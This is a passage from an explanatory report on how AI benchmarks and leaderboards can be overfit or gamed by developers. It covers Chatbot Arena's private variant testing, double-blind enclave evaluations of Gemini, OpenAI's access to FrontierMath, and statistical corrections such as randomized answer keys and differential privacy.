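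Larger margins reduced false winners further, but they also hid real improvements, which left outdated scores on the leaderboard. As the margin rose towards 20 points, the error in the published scores began to rise again under Pareto feedback on three of the four benchmarks. An evaluator who chooses a margin only to prevent false winners may therefore make the leaderboard less accurate.

### From the attack to ordinary development

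These results show what a determined attacker can do. Sending 32,768 submissions at five a day would take about 18 years. Fewer submissions would often be enough, because false-winner rates rose quickly and then levelled off. Still, few developers would submit thousands of random combinations of other companies' models. The researchers could test that many with little computation because they calculated each router's score from archived answers without running any model.

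Luck alone has a smaller effect on real leaderboards. Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score was more than one point too high on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two leaders tied at 79.2 per cent, which they would lower by 0.9 points. This correction does not account for any effect of earlier scores on later models.

Bertran and colleagues looked for that effect in their experiment with AI agents. Even after up to several hundred rounds with exact scores, the agents' results on the reused data stayed close to their results on separate data. They also condensed each improved model's design into a description of at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave it to a new agent that had never seen the scores. The new agent came within 5 per cent of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A majority vote of lucky routers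 would fail this test, because two dozen words can't specify its choice for each of a thousand questions.

But each of those agents had only one score to improve, and the ImageNet and Kaggle studies that found little overfitting also compared models by a single measure. This evidence doesn't show what happens when developers see a table of ten scores and choose which to improve next. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the weakness they found. They say answering this would require researchers to trace which comparisons guided later models and check the resulting gains on fresh examples. Similarity between models might protect these benchmarks, as it seems to have protected ImageNet, but nobody has measured this across many weightings of the scores.

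The results weaken Blum and Hardt's explanation for the earlier findings, which is that researchers unintentionally imitate the Ladder. When a benchmark has many tasks, so many models are the best at something that a developer who responds only to clear improvements can still react to many lucky results.

### Separate scores for each hazard

Users of safety tests often need separate scores, even though an evaluator could avoid much of the problem by publishing a single average. AILuminate, a benchmark run by the nonprofit MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. It publishes an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that the overall grade helps non-experts decide whether to buy or release a system, while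 the hazard grades matter because different uses carry different dangers.

Most of the grades depend on how a chatbot's rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives unsafe responses to 1 per cent of the prompts for every hazard. One chatbot has the same rates, while another has a rate of 0.5 per cent on eleven hazards and 6 per cent on self-harm, which is 0.96 per cent overall. Both receive an overall grade of Good, but the second is graded Poor on self-harm and Very Good on everything else. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils could not see the Poor grade on self-harm from the overall grade.

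Such trade-offs can arise even when no one intends to hide them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, recent studies found that training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made it worse on others. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 809 measures of how they treat users and found that the ranking changed with the weights given to the measures.

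Developers also read the hazard grades, as Ghosh and colleagues intend. To limit overfitting, the organisers keep the 12,000 official prompts confidential and let developers test their systems on separate practice prompts. They also hold reserve prompts that they can rotate into the official test to check for overfitting. But Ghosh and colleagues say they had not adopted a strict limit on the number of tests per developer.

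Grades also reveal much less than exact results. Thirteen grades with five levels each can convey at most about 30 bits of information per test. Exact counts of unsafe responses to the 1,000 prompts for each hazard could convey about 120 bits.

The Ladder would reduce this further, but it suits a competition better than a safety test. It reports the best result so far, while a chatbot's users need to know about the version they are using. If an update made a chatbot worse on self-harm, the leaderboard would keep showing the old grade. The Frontier Ladder has the same defect, because it never lists a model that is worse than its predecessors on everything. A safety evaluator has to publish bad results too, and so gives up part of the protection that both methods get by withholding them.

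Other researchers want evaluators to publish far more. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, argue for standardised public safety results, partly because outsiders cannot corroborate the tests that companies arrange privately before a release. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further, calling for evaluators to release every question, response and score by default. It argues that without this data, nobody can check whether a benchmark measures what its creators claim, and bad questions go unnoticed. Allouah and Duchi's own work supports the point, because they needed published results for individual questions to study the weakness.

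While a test is still in use, such a release would give developers its questions and the exact feedback that every method in this field tries to limit. An evaluator can better meet both demands by publishing grades while a set of prompts is in use and the full results after retiring it. Researchers would have to wait to check the grades, and the evaluator would have to keep paying for new prompts.

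## Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that opened in 2023, members of the public enter any prompt they like and vote for the better of two answers, so there is no fixed set of prompts to keep secret or retire. But in early 2025 some developers were testing many unnamed versions of a model there, while the public saw only the score of the version the developer released. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena.

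### From votes to scores

A user sends a prompt to two anonymous models, reads both answers and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that any later votes on the pair don't count towards the ranking. Simple win rates would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each model j a strength R_j such that

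P(j beats i) = e^(R_j) / (e^(R_j) + e^(R_i)).

The software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. It then rescales them so that, as in chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Differences near the top are much smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in 58 per cent of votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place.

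With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points. That is about 6 points on the Arena scale, so luck can easily move a model two places in the ranking. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points.

### Private variants and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these paired comparisons, which the site calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they say that submitting those models led them to do the study.

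*The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for the unnamed variants by collecting about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed ten variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested them in the month before releasing Llama 4. It found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker, and Meta's is high partly because the period included a major launch. The paper's NeurIPS version adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

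Meta's listed model also differed from the one people could download. Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Private testing also gave developers data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends to it, while others could request only 20 per cent of the data involving their models. Developers receive more prompts when they test more variants or their models appear in more battles. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34 per cent of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 per cent. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, together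 received 29.7 per cent.

Old Arena prompts help to predict new ones, since about 7 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much training on such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

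| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, while the score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell slightly. The model had become better at the kind of prompt Arena users send, but not in general.

### The best of 27 equal variants

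A developer can gain from private testing even if it never looks at the prompts. Suppose it submits 27 variants with the same true score. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, roughly normal, with standard error σ. The largest of k independent errors is on average

σ × ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that an error lies below x standard errors. The factor k appears because any of the variants can come first, and Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that all the others fall below it. For k = 27 the integral is about 2.0, so the best variant is expected to score 2.0 standard errors above its true level.

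The next table converts this into Arena points, assuming evenly matched opponents.

| Variants tested | Expected luck in the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 standard errors | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors | 25 points | 14 points |

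Each score on its own is an unbiased estimate, and the bias comes entirely from choosing which one to publish. It arises even without adaptation, since the developer can finish all 27 variants before the first vote. Even the Ladder cannot remove this bias, but the bias grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error.

Singh and colleagues checked the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The published margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so a 17-point gap is within the range expected by chance. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is more than two standard errors, so part of it probably reflects a real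 difference.

### What the operators dispute

The sharpest disagreement is over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. In its reply, Arena objected that their simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. Arena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. Arena's figure is a much better estimate of the gain from luck alone.

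*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that the larger figures mix luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. For example, suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measurement has a standard error of 6.3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 6.3²), or 11.8, and the best is expected to be about 24 points above the average. About 17 of those points reflect real differences between variants and 7 are luck. However, the 17 points measure appeal to Arena voters, and a rival that tests a single variant gets neither gain.

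Arena also answered that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so they did not show a different ranking. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from such differences in score. Willison criticised the operators' first public response for not addressing this point, and added that withholding the other scores hides how well a company is doing at building useful models.

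The dispute about data is largely about definitions. Arena complained that an 8.8 per cent share for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues' separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 per cent. Arena also pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts judged by an AI rather than by human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6 per cent with the Arena's. That correlation might not hold for models trained on Arena data, so the experiment doesn't show how many places they would gain on the real leaderboard.

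Arena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and large labs submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. A small lab could easily have read the earlier policy without realising that this was allowed.

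### Ways to correct the selection

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation is to publish the score of every variant, with no right to retract it. Readers could then see that a score was the best of 27 and discount it. But this would also show rivals a company's unfinished work, which might discourage testing, and it would leave the lucky score at the top of the ranking. Hays and colleagues prove that submitting copies can benefit a company even when every copy is public, because each one is another chance at first place.

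They propose making developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, the leaderboard gives the models involved the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked copy A above copy B. If A scores 1,052 and B 1,069, both receive 1,052. If the scores are reversed, A keeps its 1,069. In both cases, the company's best result is the score A earned on its own votes, so entering B doesn't raise it. To work against private testing, the method would have to cover every variant tested, including those the developer never releases.

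A simpler option is to cap how many variants a developer can test at a time. Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three, which reduces the expected luck from 2.0 standard errors to 0.85. The cap also limits how many prompts a developer can collect. But a developer could still test several batches of three, one after another, unless the cap covers the whole period before a release.

Scoring the chosen variant again, using only new votes, removes the luck completely because the new errors are independent of the choice. This works like Kaggle's private final test and requires only votes and time, but it doesn't address unequal access to prompts. If the leaderboard adds the new votes to the old ones instead, some luck remains. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60 per cent of the original bias would remain, or about 8 of the 13 points for 27 variants.

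### The rules in late 2026

Arena has changed how it labels and retires models more than how it tests them privately. The table compares the main recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Developers receive scores for unreleased variants privately and may withdraw a variant during testing |
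| Cap the number of variants | No stated cap beyond "our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No stated quota |
| Disclose every retired model | Public list |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |

Arena's main response to selection bias is a "preliminary" tag. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model that was privately tested before its release carries this tag until it receives enough new votes. Arena had earlier proposed a threshold of 2,000 votes, but the current policy doesn't specify a number or whether votes from private testing still count after the tag is removed. Arena can clearly rescore a model on new votes alone, because in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

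Other rules address the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Since November 2025, Arena has also shown a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks each model could hold given the models' confidence intervals. This helps readers see when gaps between models are too small to rely on, but if a score is the best of many private tests, its interval is centred on a value inflated by luck.

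LMArena has weakened some of its commitments to openness. In its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard and limited the vote samples for developers of unreleased models to 20 per cent. In the current policy, it promises the public "a fraction of the data" and states no limit on the conversation data that developers receive when testing unreleased models.

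Blind votes still determine the main text ranking. Since May 2026, they have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles. A separate leaderboard for AI agents, which opened in June 2026, also uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as how often users correct the agent. Arena's *Product Changelog* records the July launch of AutoEvals, which ranks models with software trained on millions of user preferences. If developers can run AutoEvals on unreleased variants, they can get more feedback without waiting for votes.

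### Limiting feedback for everyone

In early 2025, the Arena published one score for Meta's 27 variants, while Meta could receive a score for each variant and the prompts users had sent. Limiting public information therefore did not limit what Meta could learn, and it prevented readers from correcting for the selection. The code names also did not fully protect developers from one another. Singh and colleagues identified the variants by asking them, and a rival could have done the same to learn that a launch was coming.

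Commercial ties now complicate equal access, because the companies that want the most feedback are also LMArena's customers. In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies, promising equal treatment on the leaderboard and flexible pricing for nonprofits. By June 2026 the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

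Giving every developer as much feedback as Meta received would take a lot of votes. If each of the 42 developers tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes apiece, the Arena would need 3.4 million votes. It was collecting about two million a month when it launched the paid service, and its current rules reserve at least a fifth of battles for public models. The tests would use all the remaining votes for about two months. If each developer tested three variants instead, the tests would take about a week.

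## The double-blind test of Gemini

Developers who test models on Chatbot Arena can read the prompts that users send. Almost any outside test of a proprietary model has the same weakness, because an evaluator who uses the developer's online service has to send it the questions. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the evaluator can't check whether the developer complies. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own computers, but the developer would have to hand over the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to keep a test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had already argued that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

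On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, used reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had ever processed, covering dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present the method as a defence against contamination and expect it to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those of cyberattack skills.

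### Inside the enclave

The pilot ran in a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them, and that can prove which software it runs. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts its memory with a different key, which it creates each time it starts and destroys when it stops.

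Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that builds on these two abilities.

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, a stand-in that accepts the same inputs as the real model, so that the evaluator can write and debug its test code.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both parties carry out attestation. The enclave computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of its software and signs the list. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
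4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may redact passages that contain trade secrets, as long as those passages call only functions on an agreed list.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the model on the prompts.
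7. The enclave sends aggregate scores to whichever party the two have agreed on, and then shuts down.

The list of permitted functions lets an evaluator approve code it cannot read. A function that adds two tables of numbers cannot send data over a network. If the redacted passages contain only such functions, they can't send the prompts out of the enclave, whatever they calculate. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the uploads and approvals.

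The pilot departed from the last step because people had to judge the answers, so AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's responses and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the responses either. An answer to a dangerous request usually shows what the request was. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few figures. The public learned how the test worked but not how Gemini performed, because nobody published a safety score for it.

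Encryption adds less than 5 per cent computing overhead, according to measurements NVIDIA made of its own chips before the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public stand-ins for their secrets: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, but it ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many processors, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to them.

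### What the evaluators took on trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so it hosted the prompts and also had the most to gain from reading them. Using another company's cloud would have separated the two roles, but Google would have had to send its weights to a competitor's machines.

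Attestation identifies the software in an enclave, but someone still has to establish that the software is safe. Ideally, an outsider rebuilds every layer from public source code and gets the same hashes. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this. Gemini's code relied on proprietary Google components, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or hold all of it to the list of permitted functions. The enclave's operating system is open source, but each build includes private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

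Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could not have read the prompts without hiding a leak in the uninspected code or tampering with the attestation. Nothing suggests that it did either. The pilot gave strong protection against accidents, such as a server logging prompts that later end up in training data, but its protection against deliberate cheating by Google still depended partly on trusting Google.

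Attesting the software also doesn't show that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena differed from the version people could download, and a developer could likewise upload an unusually cautious version to an enclave. An evaluator could record a hash of the uploaded weights, but could only compare it with the public service if that service were attested too.

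### Scores that leave the enclave

The enclave prevents contamination by hiding the questions, but a developer needs only the scores to overfit adaptively. The majority-vote attack on Kaggle works just as well through an enclave that releases exact scores. The programs that submit its random guesses need only harmless arithmetic, so the list of permitted functions would allow them.

This danger did not arise in the pilot, because Google had finished the model before AVERI first used the prompts. It would arise if AVERI tested Gemini's successors on the same prompts, because Google could keep whatever changes had improved the last result. Google may also have learned more about which changes to try from AVERI's written findings than it would have from a single score.

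An enclave therefore works best with noisy or coarse scores, and it can make them more trustworthy. Since both parties approve the code, they can agree that it will add Laplace noise or apply the Ladder before any result leaves the enclave. Attestation then lets the developer confirm that the evaluator is following the rule, which entrants on an ordinary leaderboard have to take on trust. But a shutdown erases the enclave's memory, and a privacy budget or Ladder record has to last from one test to the next, so someone has to store it in between and make sure nobody restores an older copy with more of the budget left.

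### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Most evaluators still protect their questions by contract. The research group Epoch AI did so with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, but its contract gave OpenAI access. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. The contract also kept Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's role until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

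In a discussion under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the secrecy a mistake and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several readers replied that the agreement didn't cover the more useful application, since OpenAI could run many experimental models on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. A promise not to train rules out deliberate contamination but not this kind of adaptive overfitting. A developer that holds the solutions can also score its own models as often as it likes, so the evaluator can't limit or even count its submissions.

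The economist Paul Romer also objected to the holdout. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that a proper test needs problems nobody at OpenAI has seen, whereas OpenAI would own the holdout problems and could read them. Someone with the problems but not the solutions could still hire mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch AI has since published separate results for the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and for the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the easier Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the same comparison for an earlier model.

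| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

The ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 would be expected if access had helped, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors. With 53 problems held out, a gap must be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. In Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, probably because those problems happened to be easier. The results neither show that OpenAI benefited nor rule out a moderate benefit. A larger, randomly chosen holdout would have made the comparison more informative.

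### An exam that becomes public afterwards

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the test stays secret only until everyone has taken it. The organisers announce the rules in advance but hide the problems and the types of task. Each participant hands in a finished model before anyone outside a small committee sees a problem, and the organisers run all the models with the same software. Afterwards they publish the problems, the scoring code and the results.

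The organisers publish a hash of the encrypted problem set before the exam, so anyone can later recompute it and check that the problems haven't changed. Participants commit to one model before seeing any scores, so they cannot test 27 variants on the exam and publish only the luckiest. They also can't adapt to the exam's results, because the organisers never reuse the problems.

Cruz and Aji support their case with a 2024 experiment in which researchers wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent on the new problems. This is evidence that the problem the Olympiad addresses exists, but it doesn't show that the Olympiad would work, and nobody has held one yet.

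The plan has a gap for models whose weights are secret. Developers would run these models on their own servers, so they would receive the problems during the exam and could quietly switch to another model. Cruz and Aji would report these results separately as less reliable. An enclave could close much of this gap by holding the frozen model and the sealed problems together. Both methods still require the work of writing good new problems for every exam, and a small set of problems may favour some models by luck.

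### Public questions with random answers

In 2025 Ishida and colleagues proposed a way to publish a benchmark in full without fully revealing its answers. The evaluator rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, and picks one at random for the answer key. Nobody can work out which one the evaluator picked, so even a perfect model can't score 100 per cent unless it has learned the key.

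Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 arithmetic questions, each telling the model to add either 0 or 1 to the result. For 3 × 6, both 18 and 19 are then correct. The evaluator tosses a coin for each question and puts only one correct answer in the key. A model developed without the key will match it about 500 times if it makes no mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 16. If a model matches it 560 times, its score of 56 per cent is almost four standard deviations above the expected maximum of 50 per cent. Luck would produce a score this high less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the developer has almost certainly used the key in some way.

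The method can expose adaptive overfitting as well as contamination. If a developer used the majority-vote attack with 400 lists of guesses on this benchmark, its final list would match about 69 per cent of the key, far more than any model could match without cheating.

However, a score below the ceiling doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised part of the key. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the questions, and so would score about 30 per cent without memorisation. If it has also memorised 30 per cent of the key, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30, or 51 per cent, which looks like the score of an excellent model that has memorised nothing. The random key also makes real differences between models harder to detect. Two models that solve 80 and 90 per cent of the questions score 40 and 45 per cent, and the evaluator needs about eight times as many questions to tell them apart as reliably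 as with an ordinary key.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a method that does not change the scores. The evaluator uses a language model to rephrase the public questions with a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, and later checks whether a model has learned that pattern. In tests on models with a billion parameters, the method detected contamination that had raised accuracy by only 5 per cent, with less than one chance in a thousand of a false alarm. But it would not reveal adaptive overfitting by a developer who only compares scores, because that developer never trains on the text.

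### Saturation of public and private tests

Private tests might be expected to stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 language-model benchmarks and found no significant difference. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the top model's score s₁ and the fifth model's score s₅ with the uncertainty in that gap:

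S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the gap).

S is close to 1 when the five models' scores are almost equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions tended to be less saturated.

This is weak evidence against secrecy, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7 to 93 per cent.

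The index also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate uncertainty. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the analysis. Suppose the top model scores 92 per cent and the fifth 90 on 10,000 questions. If the test is treated as having 100 questions, the standard error is about four points and S is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000, the two-point gap is about five standard errors and S is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order changed little.

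Even a perfect measure of saturation would not measure overfitting, because it would use published scores, not true ones. Five models that have all mastered a subject without overfitting will saturate a test, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as a good outcome. Overfitting by a single developer can make a test look less saturated. If the top model in the example raised its score from 92 to 97 by tuning to the test, S would fall from 0.78 to about 0.02. The study gives reason to doubt that secrecy alone will keep a test difficult, but it doesn't show whether secrecy prevents overfitting.

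### A simulated market for benchmarks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether private tests bring scores closer to what users get from a model. Dave and colleagues could not observe this in a real market, so they simulated one with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Language models played the companies, the funders and a regulator. Each company invested in skills such as reasoning, coding and safety, partly based on which ones the benchmarks seemed to reward. Dave and colleagues then compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched most closely.

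When all the benchmarks became private, this gap shrank on ten of them and widened on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened because of the hidden questions, since Dave and colleagues had assumed that a private test measures a slightly different mix of skills from its public version. The clinical test depended mainly on knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning, where the companies had become strong. For example, if a model rates 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning, moving a weight of 0.2 from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by 0.04, even though the model is the same.

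When the private tests kept the same mix of skills as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about secrecy itself. It does offer a plausible reason for evaluators to match private questions carefully to the public ones. The ImageNet replication similarly showed how much scores can change with the choice of photographs. Dave and colleagues chose the skill weights themselves and present the results as hypotheses for studies of real leaderboards. Which benchmarks got worse also depended on whose satisfaction was measured. With only safety-minded customers, four of the 13 results changed direction.

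### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Critics of secret tests argue that outsiders can't check whether the questions are good. Cruz and Aji write that without the tasks and the details of the evaluation, researchers struggle to tell why a score changed or learn anything from it. Errors in a test can also distort comparisons. Cruz and Aji cite GSM8K, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes. Because GSM8K was public, researchers could remove its faulty questions, and Llama then made eight times as many mistakes as Claude.

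FrontierMath shows how many errors can remain in a private test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. By then, developers and journalists had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half. Few outsiders could have found the errors sooner, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems.

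Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version but that the rankings stayed similar. A buyer could still have used the old scores to choose between models with little loss, but an official relying on them would have underestimated how capable AI had become. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87 per cent of Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent of Tier 4.

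GSM8K's faulty questions had been public for years before the clean-up, so publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Epoch AI found FrontierMath's errors itself, with the help of AI, so a private evaluator can correct its own test if it decides to look for errors. But when a test is secret, readers depend on the evaluator to look, and in a double-blind test the developer does too. If AVERI had misjudged one of Gemini's answers, Google could not have pointed out the mistake, because it could not see the prompt or the answer.

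## Differentially private safety audits when the developer adapts

AVERI gave Google a confidential report on Gemini, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model was. An auditor could instead use differential privacy, publishing safety statistics with random noise added to limit what readers can infer about any single record. Whether this works depends on what the auditor counts as a record. Even if it works, a developer that knows which statistics are noisiest has a reason to neglect the harms those statistics measure.

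### Whom the noise protects

Suppose an auditor publishes a model's accuracy on 5,000 test items at ε = 1. One item can change the accuracy by 1/5,000, or 0.02 percentage points, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.02 points. The noise exceeds 0.1 points in fewer than 1% of releases, so readers lose almost no precision.

Suppose the auditor wants to publish the average safety score of six developers, on a scale from 0 to 100, without revealing any one developer's score. One developer's score can move the average by up to 100/6, or 16.7 points, so at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 16.7 points. In 55 per cent of cases, the published average would be wrong by more than ten points. The auditor would need a hundred developers to bring the noise scale down to one point.

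Differential privacy can protect test items, or the people whose records an auditor uses, with little loss of accuracy. But hiding one developer among a few takes so much noise that the results are no longer informative. Evaluators who need to protect a company's secrets usually redact them instead.

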